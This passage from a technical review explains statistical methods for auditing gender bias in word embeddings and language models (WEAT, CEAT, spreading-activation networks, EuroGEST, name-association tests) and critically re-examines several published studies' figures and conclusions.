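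They illustrate this with random numbers that contain no bias. In one sample, chosen for being unusual, the WEAT effect size was 1.27 with a p-value below 0.01. When they compared the individual distances instead, the difference for one attribute set had a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.061, and the interval for the other included zero. A seemingly large effect size can therefore go with a very small difference in distance, though one hand-picked sample doesn't show how often WEAT misleads.

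Resampling the words gives a more realistic interval for a contrast. The auditor draws a new list of the same length from the male-typed words, with repeats allowed, and does the same for the female-typed words and for each set of gender words. The auditor then recalculates the contrast and repeats the procedure several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two topics, the auditor records the difference between their contrasts in each round, using the same resampled gender words for both. Even this interval will tend to be too narrow, because eight words can't represent all the words that might have been on the list, and only longer lists can fix that.

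Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak instead propose a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates an average for each word and an overall average together. Estimates based on little data move towards the overall average, so a few odd distances have less influence. The model's intervals were fairly wide. They also add control lists of neutral words and of ordinary words about people. For gender topics, such controls help to show whether a lean is specific to work. If words like *table* and *sleep* tilt towards men as much as the professions do, the lean is a general property of the vectors.

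With chat models, the same prompt can produce different answers, and it is tempting to collect hundreds of them. They do not count as hundreds of independent items. If a topic has *k* prompts with *n* answers each, the standard error of its average score is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{prompts}}^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{answers}}^2}{kn}}$$

Suppose the average score is 50% and the true rates of different prompts have a standard deviation of 15 points. Ten prompts with 200 answers each give a standard error of 4.9 points. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent would give 1.1. Forty prompts with 50 answers each also produce 2,000 answers, but reduce the standard error from 4.9 to 2.6 points. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) collected 200 responses to each vignette, a short description of a person, and clustered the standard errors by vignette, so the calculation treats answers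 to the same vignette as related.

Rewording also adds variation. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, used language models to label tweets as offensive or hateful. Repeated runs of one setup agreed closely, with a median kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. Changing the task design for the same tweets reduced the median to 0.76, on a slightly different version of kappa. Task design and choice of model together made the variance of the estimated share of offensive tweets 76.7 times as large as expected from sampling alone, and 110.6 times for hate speech. A margin of error based only on repeated answers would therefore be about nine or ten times too narrow. These multipliers don't carry over directly to a bias audit, because labeling tweets is a different task and an audit of one model would not include the variance due to model choice. But the study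 does show that near-identical repeats are weak evidence of a stable result.

Marcuzzi and colleagues built such variation into their bias tests by creating 54 versions of each prompt, combining rephrasings of its parts with two orders of presentation. They collected 25 answers to each version. Their significance test swapped all 1,350 answers to a prompt as a single block, so the extra versions did not count as new evidence.

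An auditor can also check whether a topic's contrast changes sign under any of the wordings. *BiAxisBias* (2026) applies a similar check to models, recording whether the order of two models reverses at least once across four test procedures. But a single sign change means little when a topic's contrast is near zero. If the true contrast is 0.05 and each wording gives an independent estimate with a standard error of 0.05, five wordings have a 58% chance of producing at least one negative result. The number of wordings with each sign and the average contrast across wordings are more informative.

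Errors in the code can distort results more than any of these problems. Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, repeated several tests that put WEAT words into sentences. For the language model ELMo, a published career–family effect of −0.38 became 1.38, and an occupation effect of −0.27 became 1.21, because the original code had retrieved vectors for characters instead of words. For BERT, a career–family effect went from −0.34 to 1.05, which they attribute to cleaned-up sentence templates and differences in model version. Readers of the original figures would have seen clear reversals of the stereotypes. Before reporting a reversal, an auditor should test the code on a topic whose direction is not in doubt, for example by checking that *king* and *queen* fall on the expected sides.

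### Testing whether topics differ

Once each topic has an effect and a standard error, the auditor can test whether the effects differ by more than chance. Cochran's Q, a statistic from meta-analysis, adds up the squared distances of the effects from their weighted average:

$$Q=\sum_k w_k(\hat\theta_k-\bar\theta)^2,\qquad w_k=\frac{1}{SE_k^2},\qquad \bar\theta=\frac{\sum_k w_k\hat\theta_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

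Here $\hat\theta_k$ is the effect for topic *k*, such as its stereotype contrast. If all topics had the same true effect, Q would on average equal its degrees of freedom, which is the number of topics minus one. I² expresses the excess as a share of the observed variation:

$$I^2=\max\left(0,\frac{Q-(K-1)}{Q}\right)$$

Suppose an audit finds contrasts of 0.30 for home versus career, 0.25 for arts versus science, 0.10 for traits and −0.05 for professions, each with a standard error of 0.15, and suppose for now that the estimates are independent. Their average is 0.15, and the squared distances from it add up to 0.075. Dividing by 0.15² gives a Q of about 3.3 on 3 degrees of freedom, and I² is 10%. The p-value is 0.34, so four topics with the same true contrast would produce estimates at least this different about a third of the time.

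The 95% interval for professions runs from about −0.34 to 0.24, so the negative value is not evidence of a reversal. The interval also includes a stereotype twice as strong as the one measured for traits. But the test doesn't show that the topics are alike either, because with only four topics, a standard approximate interval for I² runs from 0 to about 86%.

If the standard errors were 0.05 instead, Q would be 30 and I² would be 90%, which is strong evidence that the topics differ. The interval for professions would still run from −0.15 to 0.05, which includes zero. We need a large Q to claim that the strength of bias differs between topics, but we can claim that bias reverses in a topic only if the interval for that topic's contrast lies entirely below zero.

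Topics are rarely independent, because they share gender words and sometimes topic words. If an unusual set of male words raises all four contrasts, the error cancels when the auditor compares topics, and the ordinary Q understates the evidence for a difference. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the corrected Q in the example would be 6.7 and the p-value 0.08. Resampling the shared words jointly, as described above, automatically accounts for this correlation.

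Testing many topics also produces false positives. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) covers 92 association tests, 34 of them on gender. If no bias existed, 92 tests at the 5% level would yield an average of 4.6 significant results. The Holm–Bonferroni method limits the chance of getting any false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

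In the four-topic example, home versus career has a two-sided p-value of 0.046, which would be significant if it were the only topic tested. The threshold for the smallest of four p-values is 0.0125, so after the correction no topic has a significant contrast in either direction. The p-values need to be two-sided because WEAT's usual one-sided test can't detect a reversal.

### Pooling over sentence contexts

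In language models such as BERT, a word's vector changes with the sentence around it, so a WEAT result from one set of sentences may not hold in other contexts. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, introduced the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) to cover many contexts. They collected Reddit comments from 2014 that contained the WEAT words and computed each word's vector in each comment. They then picked one vector at random for every word, calculated a WEAT effect size, and repeated this 10,000 times.

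To combine the results, CEAT uses a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies from context to context and estimates the average of that distribution. Each effect size $ES_i$ gets a weight that depends on its own variance $V_i$ and on the variance between samples, $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$, which CEAT estimates from Q:

$$\text{pooled effect}=\frac{\sum_i v_i\,ES_i}{\sum_i v_i},\qquad v_i=\frac{1}{V_i+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}$$

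When the contexts differ a lot, the between-sample variance is much larger than the within-sample variance, so the weights are nearly equal and the pooled effect is close to a plain average.

The table shows the pooled effects for gender. In each cell, the first number comes from randomly drawn sentences and the second from a fixed set used for all four models.

| Gender test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
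|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career / family | 1.27 / 1.31 | 0.92 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.11 | 0.36 / 0.34 |
| Maths / arts | 0.64 / 0.71 | 0.41 / 0.20 | 0.24 / 0.23 | −0.01 / −0.14 |
| Science / arts | 0.33 / 0.51 | −0.07 / 0.17 | 0.26 / 0.35 | −0.16 / −0.05 |

GPT-2 appears to follow the stereotype for career and go against it for maths and science. BERT's science result changes direction depending on which sentences are used, yet the p-value is below 10⁻³⁰ in both cases. Taken at face value, the two results would be very strong evidence for opposite conclusions.

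The p-values are tiny because there are so many samples. If effect sizes vary between samples with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 10,000 has a standard error of 0.005, so even a pooled effect of 0.01 counts as significant. Guo and Caliskan found that five tests, including GPT-2's maths test, were significant with 10,000 samples but not with 1,000. The samples also reuse the same short word lists. With eight words per set, the choice of words can add a standard error of up to about 0.5 to an effect near zero, and drawing more sentences doesn't reduce that error.

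CEAT's formula does not correct for this. Guo and Caliskan set $V_i$ to the variance of the word associations, which is the square of the WEAT denominator. This variance measures how much the words differ from one another, not how uncertain the effect size is. The p-value therefore tests only whether the average over this pool of sentences differs from zero for these particular words.

Husse and Spitz got similar CEAT results in most of their replications, but GPT-2's career effect fell from 0.34 to 0.03. They also question what a negative score means. It may reflect an association in the model that runs against the stereotype, or the sampled comments may just happen to use the words in unusual contexts.

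Pooling also hides how much the effects vary. If GPT-2's career effects were normally distributed with a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 24% of the samples would show an effect opposite to the stereotype. A pooled effect near zero could mean that the effect is near zero in almost every context, or that strong effects in both directions cancel out. Each sample is also a WEAT, which removes the lean before the effects are pooled.

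An auditor who uses CEAT should therefore report the share of samples with a negative effect and the range that covers 95% of all samples, along with the pooled effect and an interval from resampling the words. Sentences from the intended use, such as job advertisements for a hiring tool, would be more relevant than old Reddit comments. If the sign differs between the two sources, the auditor should give both results instead of averaging them.

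## Four gender topics compared in people and two language models

The mixed signs in Llama 3.1 come from a study by Abramski and colleagues, who measured gender bias on the same four topics in people and in two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The topics were personality traits, professions, home versus career, and arts versus science. The researchers concluded that gender bias follows a consistent pattern across topics in people but not in the models.

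The study started from dual process theories in psychology, which distinguish fast, associative thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Abramski and colleagues expected stereotypes to be strong in free associations but weak in definitions and categories, because being male is not part of the meaning of *doctor*. To test this, they built a separate word network for each kind of knowledge.

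### Three networks of words

All the networks started from the same list of about 12,000 words. The free associations layer links each word to the answers it prompts, with heavier links for more frequent answers. The definitions layer links each word to the words that define it. If a doctor is "a person licensed to practice medicine", *doctor* is linked to *person*, *licensed*, *practice* and *medicine*. The categories layer links each word to its synonyms, antonyms, and broader and narrower terms, such as *physician* and *neurologist*.

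The human free associations came from Small World of Words, an experiment in which thousands of participants gave over 3 million answers. Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) had repeated the experiment with the models in *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, asking each model for three associations with every word, 100 times. The models also wrote their own definitions and category relations. The human versions of those two layers came from WordNet, a large lexical database of English, so "people" there refers to a reference work rather than to participants' answers.

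The models' category layers also contain many links that aren't category relations. For example, *chair* has no antonym, but the models tended to supply an association such as *table* anyway. When Abramski and colleagues tested which layers could be merged without losing much structure, they could merge the association and category layers in both models, but could not merge any of the human layers. A model's category layer is partly a second set of associations, so we should expect the two layers to differ less in models than in people.

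### Spreading activation

The researchers measured bias with five pairs of gender words: *woman* and *man*, *female* and *male*, *mother* and *father*, *girl* and *boy*, and *feminine* and *masculine*. They tested these pairs against 172 target words. The traits and home-versus-career topics each had 25 female-typed and 25 male-typed words, and the professions and arts-versus-science topics each had 18 of each.

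The strength of the association between a gender word and a target comes from a simulation called spreading activation:

1. The researchers give one gender word, such as *man*, a starting amount of activation equal to the number of words in the network.
2. At each step, every active word keeps half of its activation and passes the other half to its neighbors. Heavier links carry a larger share.
3. The process stops after twice as many steps as the network's diameter, which is the number of links between the two words that are furthest apart.
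4. The researchers record how much activation has reached each target, then start again from the next gender word.

Suppose *man* starts with 100 units and has two neighbors, *doctor* with a link of weight 3 and *boy* with a link of weight 7. After one step, *man* has 50 units, *doctor* 15 and *boy* 35. In the next step, *doctor* passes on half of its 15 units and receives 7.5 from *man*. Abramski and colleagues give a simplified example in which *doctor* ends with 0.3 when the process starts from *man* and 0.2 when it starts from *woman*, so the network links doctors more strongly with men.

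The method imitates semantic priming, the tendency to recognize a word faster after seeing a related one. Abramski and colleagues (2024) checked the method against human reaction times for 50 words, each preceded by a related or an unrelated word. Higher activation correlated with shorter reaction times in the human network and in those of three models, with correlations between −0.61 and −0.66. This is good evidence that the method can distinguish a related pair like *doctor*–*nurse* from an unrelated one like *doctrine*–*nurse*, but the difference between *man*–*doctor* and *woman*–*doctor* is much subtler. The check also covered only free associations, not definitions or categories.

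The scoring comes from Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*. They first rescale the activations so that well-connected words don't dominate. Then, for each target *t* and each pair of gender words, they calculate

$$D_F(t)=a_{\text{woman}}(t)-a_{\text{man}}(t),\qquad D_M(t)=a_{\text{man}}(t)-a_{\text{woman}}(t)$$

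where *a* is the rescaled activation. $D_F$ applies to female-typed targets and $D_M$ to male-typed ones, so a positive value always agrees with the stereotype. With 25 targets and five pairs, each list of traits gives 125 differences.

A Wilcoxon test then turns each list into a one-sided score. It ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive ones with those of the negative ones. The usual effect size for this test is its *z* score divided by the square root of the number of differences. For lists of this length, the maximum effect size is about 0.87, which occurs when every difference has the same sign.

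### A consistent path in people

In the human networks, all four topics showed a similar pattern, with bias strongest in the free-association layer and much weaker in the definition and category layers. In the models, the pattern depended on the topic, and bias did not reliably fall from one layer to another. The differences between layers were also smaller, especially for female-typed words in Mistral.

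In people, bias is consistent in how it changes between layers, but not always in its direction. In the human categories layer, male-typed words had positive scores but female-typed words had negative ones. *Nurse* and *laundry*, like *doctor* and *business*, therefore tended to lie closer to the male words. Abramski and colleagues suggest that this comes from the use of *man* to mean humanity in general, a sense that WordNet may include.

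Web text has a similar male default. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* used word vectors from over 630 billion words of text and found that 30 words for people in general, such as *humanity*, were closer to words for men than to words for women. This makes the explanation plausible, although the study did not use WordNet's categories.

### Opposite leans in Llama 3.1

The mixed signs in Llama 3.1's definitions layer are those of the male-typed words, which agreed with the stereotype only for traits and arts versus science. For traits and professions, Abramski and colleagues also discuss the female-typed words, which makes it possible to look for a lean:

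| Topic | Score for female-typed words | Score for male-typed words | Both sets lie closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professions | Positive | Negative | Women |
| Traits | Negative | Positive | Men |

The last column follows from the definitions of the scores. A negative score for male-typed professions means that jobs like *engineer* are closer to the female words, and a positive score for female-typed professions means that jobs like *nurse* are also closer to the female words. Abramski and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same signs, writing that all professions are more strongly associated with men and all traits with women.

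The signs contradict this conclusion. They are more likely to be correct, since the results and discussion sections agree on them for male-typed words and only the sentence interpreting them contradicts them. Either way, the lean differs by topic, which Abramski and colleagues also recognize when they suggest that the bias is tied more to the topics than to the individual words.

It is unclear whether either topic also has a reversed stereotype. Adding the two one-sided scores would answer this if they were average differences, but they are Wilcoxon effect sizes, which mainly reflect how consistently the differences go in one direction. For example, male-typed professions might lie closer to women by 0.01 in every comparison, for an effect of −0.87, while female-typed professions lie closer to women by 0.05 on average, with enough exceptions to reduce their effect to 0.60. The effects would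 then add up to −0.27, which looks like a reversal, even though the average differences add up to 0.04, which agrees with the stereotype.

The differences in this layer may also be very small. Abramski and colleagues describe the activations in Llama 3.1's definitions layer as mostly homogeneous, apart from a few pairs such as *father* and *parent*. The simulation itself tends to produce this result, because activation that keeps spreading through a connected network eventually settles into the same pattern wherever it started. The test therefore relies on whatever differences remain when the process stops.

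With the rescaling from the 2025 study, a target that all ten gender words activate equally would have an activation of about 0.316 for each word. If the female words instead gave 0.317 and the male words 0.315 for every male-typed profession, the effect size would be −0.87, the strongest possible result against the stereotype, even though the activations differ by only 0.002. An auditor using this method should therefore report the average differences along with the effect sizes.

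A lean towards one gender could come from how definitions are worded. Many definitions of professions begin with "a person who", so activation can reach most jobs through *person*. If Llama 3.1's definitions linked *person* more closely to the female words than to the male ones, every profession would tilt towards women, whether female-typed or not. Definitions of traits would use other common words, such as *quality* or *showing*, which could tilt the other way. Removing *person* from the network and repeating the test would show whether this explanation is right.

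The rescaling method can also change which group a network links more strongly with an emotion. Abramski and colleagues (2025) measured emotions towards the two main US political parties. With one common method, the human network linked all eight emotions more strongly with Republicans, including opposites such as joy and sadness. With another, it linked anger and fear more strongly with Republicans but trust more strongly with Democrats. They chose the second method because it fitted the theory of emotions better.

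For gender adjectives, both methods gave similar patterns. Rescaling also can't fully explain why Llama 3.1 leans in opposite directions on traits and professions. It multiplies all the activations from a gender word by the same number before adjusting each target, which would push traits and professions in the same direction. That push could still change the sign of one of them.

### Are the models' biases "random and unstable"?

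Abramski and colleagues conclude from the differences between topics that stereotypes in language models are "random and unstable", but their data do not establish this. The same differences could appear every time the test is run. To show that the bias is random, the researchers would need to repeat the test and find that the differences between topics change.

The researchers describe no repeat runs and no confidence intervals for the effect sizes. The 100 answers per word in the free associations layer don't show whether the results are stable, because they all went into a single network. Splitting them into two sets of 50 and building a network from each would be a simple test. For definitions and categories, the researchers would have to prompt the models again, ideally with different wording, since they acknowledge that their results may depend on how they phrased the prompts.

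The number of differences also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 90 differences for a list of professions come from 18 words, each compared using the same five pairs of gender words. If only the words count as independent, an effect must reach roughly 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.21 if all 90 differences count as independent. For traits and home versus career, which have 25 words in each list, the threshold would be about 0.39.

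A single pair of gender words could also have a large influence on the results. In Llama 3.1's free associations, *masculine* strongly activated many of the male-typed traits. This is unsurprising because the word describes traits that people consider typical of men. It is weaker evidence of whether the model links those traits with fathers or boys. Leaving out one pair at a time would show whether a result depends on *feminine* and *masculine*.

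The study also covers only two models, so even if both had unstable profiles, this would not show that larger or newer models do. Because they differ in both training data and size, it isn't possible to tell from this study what causes the differences between topics.

### Traits in the earlier studies

Two earlier analyses make the trait result look less erratic. In 2024 and 2025, Abramski and colleagues applied the same method to free associations from people, Mistral, Llama and Anthropic's Haiku. They used 25 female-typed adjectives, such as *gentle*, and 25 male-typed ones, such as *dominant*. The table gives the effects from the 2024 paper, with signs arranged so that positive values agree with the stereotype.

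| Network | Female-typed adjectives | Male-typed adjectives | Stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.686 | 0.695 | Almost equal |
| Haiku | 0.669 | 0.412 | Female-typed |
| Mistral | 0.323 | 0.200 | Female-typed |
| Llama | 0.153 | 0.722 | Male-typed |

All eight effects are positive, so none of the models showed a reversed stereotype about traits in its free associations. But the three smallest fall below the rough threshold of 0.39, so Mistral's stereotype and the female side of Llama's are less certain than the published significance levels suggest.

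Llama's scores are much more uneven than the others. Its score is strong for male-typed adjectives and weak for female-typed ones, which is what a stereotype combined with a lean towards men would produce. If this lean carried over to the definitions layer while the stereotype weakened, the female-typed score would turn negative and the male-typed score would stay positive. Abramski and colleagues report these signs in that layer. This supports the signs over their conflicting statement that traits lean towards women, and it suggests some continuity between the two layers.

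The comparison isn't exact because the word lists changed. Some of the adjectives did not appear in every network of the 2026 study, so *assertive*, for example, became *assert*. The male-typed list also lost *analytical*, *decisive* and *greedy* and gained *adventure*, *boast* and *opinion*. Abramski and colleagues warn that a change in part of speech could affect the results. The 2025 study also tested gender only through traits, so it can't be used to tell whether the models were biased in the same direction on other topics.

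### Topics in human language

Large collections of human text are another baseline. Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, trained word vectors on seven collections of English conversations, books, films and television, totaling more than 65 million words. They ran WEAT on three stereotypes and one attitude, the association of women with good and men with bad.

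| Women / men | Effect across all seven collections | Lowest and highest in a single collection |
|---|---|---|
| Home / work | 0.76 | −0.13 to 1.09 |
| Reading / maths | 0.55 | 0.17 to 1.62 |
| Good / bad | 0.53 | −0.19 to 0.96 |
| Arts / science | 0.44 | −0.44 to 0.91 |

All four overall effects are significant and in the expected direction. They don't differ from one another by more than chance (Cochran's Q is about 2.2 on 3 degrees of freedom). When Charlesworth and colleagues looked at the two sides of each topic separately, female-typed words lay closer to women and male-typed words closer to men, so both sides contributed to the consistent direction.

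Single collections were less consistent. Four of the 28 individual effects were negative, although none significantly so. In films and television for children, the home/work effect was 0.97 and the arts/science effect was −0.44. The gap is about 2.6 standard errors if the two estimates are independent, but it is the largest of the 42 gaps between topics within a collection, so it could be due to chance. An auditor who had only this collection might still conclude that children's television reversed the stereotype about science. Pooling seven collections reduces such noise, but Abramski and colleagues had only one network for each model and layer.

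Human text can also lean in opposite directions for different topics. Charlesworth and colleagues tested 170 traits and 82 occupations without first sorting them into male-typed and female-typed lists. They found that 76% of the traits lay closer to women, while 62% of the occupations lay closer to men. Abramski and colleagues describe the same leans in Llama 3.1's definitions, but the signs in their results imply the reverse. Publishing the average activations for each topic would show which is correct.

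The result for professions can depend a lot on which words are chosen. In the human text, *designer* and *technician*, which Abramski and colleagues list as female-typed, were closer to men, while *dentist* and *farmer*, which they list as male-typed, were closer to women. Most single-word results in the human text were too noisy to be significant, so these words are not necessarily on the wrong lists. But words with a weak or disputed stereotype reduce the contrast for professions, which makes its sign easier to change.

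Languages with a stronger gender stereotype on one topic also tend to have stronger ones on others, though the correlations are far from perfect. Napp (2023), in *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, measured stereotypes about careers, maths and science in the Wikipedia text of 82 languages. The career stereotype had a correlation of 0.52 with the maths stereotype and 0.51 with the science stereotype, and the correlation between maths and science was 0.75. In general web text, the three correlations were only 0.24, 0.38 and 0.47. Even a correlation of 0.52 means that the strength of the career stereotype accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the maths stereotype. These correlations concern relative strength, so two stereotypes can be correlated even in languages where one of them is reversed.

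### Topics within individual people

None of these results shows that individual people are consistent across topics. Charlesworth and colleagues treat their results as a measure of stereotypes shared by a society, and the Small World of Words network combines free associations from thousands of participants. If a third of the participants held only the career stereotype, a third only the science stereotype and a third only the trait stereotype, the combined network would still show all three.

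This makes the comparison with models unequal. Each model's free associations come from asking one system the same questions 100 times, which is more like questioning one person repeatedly than questioning a population. Combining many people's answers averages out their individual quirks, but repeating the questions to one model doesn't remove that model's quirks. The human network could therefore look more consistent even if a typical person's topic profile were as uneven as a model's. A fairer test would compare individual models with individual people, or a combined network from many models with the human one.

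Testing individuals would require reliable measurements. IAT scores correlate at about 0.50 between sessions. If tests of two topics were both this reliable, their scores would correlate at no more than about 0.50, even if people's underlying biases on the two topics were perfectly aligned. A low correlation between career and science scores could therefore reflect noise in the tests, and researchers would need several sessions per person to distinguish that noise from a real difference between topics.

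## How stable topic profiles are across models and languages

Testing two small models isn't enough to tell whether uneven topic profiles are peculiar to each model or common to most models. Researchers have to test many models on the same topics and check whether each topic's bias has the same sign in every model and whether the topics rank in the same order of strength.

It helps to split each result into parts. If $\theta_{mk}$ is the effect for model *m* on topic *k*, then

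$$\theta_{mk}=\mu+a_m+b_k+c_{mk}$$

Here μ is the average bias over all models and topics, $a_m$ is how far model *m*'s overall bias differs from that average, and $b_k$ is the difference for topic *k* that all models share. The remainder, $c_{mk}$, is specific to model *m* on topic *k*. Models share a profile if the $c_{mk}$ are small compared with the $b_k$. A model is equally biased on every topic only if $b_k+c_{mk}$ is close to zero for every topic, so models can share a profile even if none of them is equally biased on every topic.

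### Sixteen gender stereotypes in thirty languages

The widest comparison for gender builds on GEST, a set of 3,565 English sentences from *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues, 2023). With advice from five gender experts, they grouped more than 100 stereotypes into 16 categories, seven about women and nine about men. Professional translators then wrote first-person sentences for each category, such as "I am emotional". The English sentence doesn't reveal the speaker's gender, but a Slovak translation has to use either *emotívny* for a man or *emotívna* for a woman.

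*EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) machine-translated the sentences into 29 other European languages, then tested 24 open models. Where the grammar marks the speaker's gender, the study compared the masculine and feminine forms of the sentence. Otherwise it put the sentence into a frame ending in "he said" or "she said".

For each version, they averaged the log probability that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word). Calling these averages $\bar\ell_{\text{masc}}$ and $\bar\ell_{\text{fem}}$, the masculine rate of a sentence is

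$$r_{\text{masc}}=\sigma(\bar\ell_{\text{masc}}-\bar\ell_{\text{fem}})=\frac{e^{\bar\ell_{\text{masc}}}}{e^{\bar\ell_{\text{masc}}}+e^{\bar\ell_{\text{fem}}}}$$

where σ is the logistic function. A rate of 0.5 means that the model finds both versions equally likely. The formula in the paper has the two terms the other way round. If a typical token has a probability of 0.12 in the masculine version and 0.08 in the feminine one, the masculine rate should be 0.6, as the paper's definition in words implies, but the printed formula gives 0.4. This is probably only a misprint. Rowe and colleagues report lower rates for stereotypes about women than for those about men, and if they had used the printed formula, that result would mean that all 24 models reversed the usual stereotypes.

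Averaging over tokens also makes the effects look small. If a model assigns "he" twice the probability of "she" in a twelve-token sentence and the other tokens' probabilities stay the same, the masculine rate is only 0.514. The difference shrinks further in languages where the tokenizer splits words into more tokens, so the ranking of stereotypes within a language is easier to interpret than the size of an effect across languages.

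The masculine rate includes any overall lean a model has towards one gender. To correct for this, Rowe and colleagues estimate a default masculine rate for each model and language by averaging the rates for the seven stereotypes about women and seven of those about men. They then measure how far each stereotype's rate differs from this default in the direction of the stereotyped gender. In their example, the default is 0.60 and sentences about women being neat have a rate of 0.45, so the model leans towards the stereotype by 0.15.

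Because the default is calculated from the stereotyped sentences themselves, it can't show which set of stereotypes a bias comes from. Suppose a model's rate is 0.60 for neutral sentences and for stereotypes about men, but 0.50 for stereotypes about women. The default would be 0.55, and the model would appear to lean towards both sets of stereotypes by 0.05, even though it treats stereotypes about men the same as neutral sentences. A set of neutral sentences would give a better default.

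For an overall score, Rowe and colleagues divide the average masculine rate for stereotypes about men by the average for stereotypes about women. Averages of 0.66 and 0.54 would give a ratio of 1.22. A ratio above 1 means overall agreement with the stereotypes.

### Thirteen stereotypes that recur and three that don't

Rowe and colleagues conclude that 13 of the 16 stereotypes are present across all the models and languages. The strongest are that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. The models therefore have many of the same biases, but none is equally biased on every topic.

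The claim about the 13 stereotypes has exceptions in individual languages. In Czech, all three of the European models that Rowe and colleagues examined in detail placed "men are childish" on the feminine side. The other three stereotypes (women are weak, men are providers, and men are sexual) came out neutral or reversed in most languages, but in Slovenian all three models firmly linked weakness with women.

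For "men are sexual", Rowe and colleagues adopt an explanation from Pikuliak and colleagues, who had found the same reversal. The sentences concern sex and desirability, and much text sexualizes women, so the models may have learned that stereotype more strongly than the one about men. If so, the negative score reflects a different gender stereotype, not the absence of one.

A similar conflict might affect "men are providers". Pikuliak and colleagues looked at 166 sentences that expressed stereotypes about men but used words such as *family* or *kids*. In English models that generate text, these sentences had an average masculine score of 0.96, the same as stereotypes about women, compared with 1.16 for stereotypes about men. Unlike the rate in EuroGEST, this score is a ratio of probabilities and can exceed 1. The models seem to have responded more to the subject of family than to the sentences'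 meaning. Sentences about providing for a family could get low masculine scores for the same reason, although neither study tests this.

Larger models had the same profile, but stronger. In five sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, every stereotype except the three weak ones tended to grow with model size. The overall ratio rose with size in every model family, and further training to follow instructions did not consistently reduce it. Ratios were generally higher in languages that a model officially supports, so a low score in a poorly supported language may only mean that the model knows the language less well.

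Pikuliak and colleagues had already found an average correlation of 0.83 between 33 English models' scores for the 16 stereotypes. Part of this agreement comes from the difference in scores between stereotypes about men and stereotypes about women. If the average scores of these two groups differ by two standard deviations of the scores within a group, two models will have a correlation of about 0.5 even if they order the stereotypes within each group at random. Correlating how strongly the models lean towards each stereotype, instead of their masculine scores, would remove this effect.

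Some models don't fit the shared profile. Multilingual BERT had unusually weak stereotypes in English, and its overall bias in Slavic languages sometimes ran against stereotypes. Phi-1 also had a low score for its size. Multilingual BERT's training data was only Wikipedia and Phi-1's was only text about programming, so the shared profile may come largely from the web text that most models have in common. Agreement among models that share training text is weaker evidence than agreement among models with unrelated training data.

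### Word associations in eight chat models

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a test that needs only a model's answers, whereas EuroGEST needs access to its probabilities. A prompt lists words such as *wedding* and *office* in random order and asks the model to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. The score is the share of words paired with Julia that are stereotypically female, plus the share paired with Ben that are stereotypically male, minus 1. It runs from −1 (fully reversed) to 1 (fully stereotyped).

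The paper's worked example uses slightly different arithmetic from its printed formula. In the example, Julia gets 3 of 7 wedding words and Ben gets 6 of 7 office words, for a score of 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. The printed formula divides by the number of words each name received, which gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. The two versions always agree on the sign. The example's version is also a stereotype contrast, since it equals Julia's share of the female-typed words minus her share of the male-typed words.

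Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They found bias on 19 of them when they averaged results over the models and several versions of the prompt. The two exceptions were negative associations with Asian and Hispanic names. For sexual orientation, one of the 19, the bias was reversed, and the models tended to link gay people with positive words.

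The table shows main-run scores for three gender topics, taken from the supplement by Bai and colleagues. "Power" pairs words such as *leader* with men and words such as *supporter* with women. An asterisk marks scores whose 95% interval includes zero.

| Model | Career | Science | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.16* |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.05* |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
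| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.11 | 0.01* | 0.00* |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.01* | 0.03* | 0.08* |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0.00* | 0.07* | 0.22 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.04* | 0.22 | 0.24 |

No score is negative, so all the clear effects run in the same direction. Bai and colleagues write that all eight models reproduce the science stereotype, but in this run three of the eight scores are too close to zero to confirm that. In an earlier pilot with six models, every science score was clearly positive, but Llama 2 Chat 7B had a slightly negative career score (−0.07, with an interval below zero).

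The order of the topics is less stable. Career ranked first in GPT-4 and both Claude models, science in GPT-3.5, and power in the three Llama models. Much of this variation could depend on the prompt. Llama 2 Chat 70B's career score was 0.04 in the main run, 0.38 with a second wording and 0.65 with a third, which put career first in that model too.

Some differences between models persisted across wordings. In all three wordings, GPT-4 linked fat people with negative words (0.41, 0.44 and 0.33) and Claude 3 Opus did the opposite (−0.27, −0.48 and −0.49). All six intervals exclude zero. The average over the eight models in the main run was 0.08, which describes neither model. The reversed result for sexual orientation was also stable in GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The other models' scores varied or were near zero, and the three Llama models gave no usable answers in the main run.

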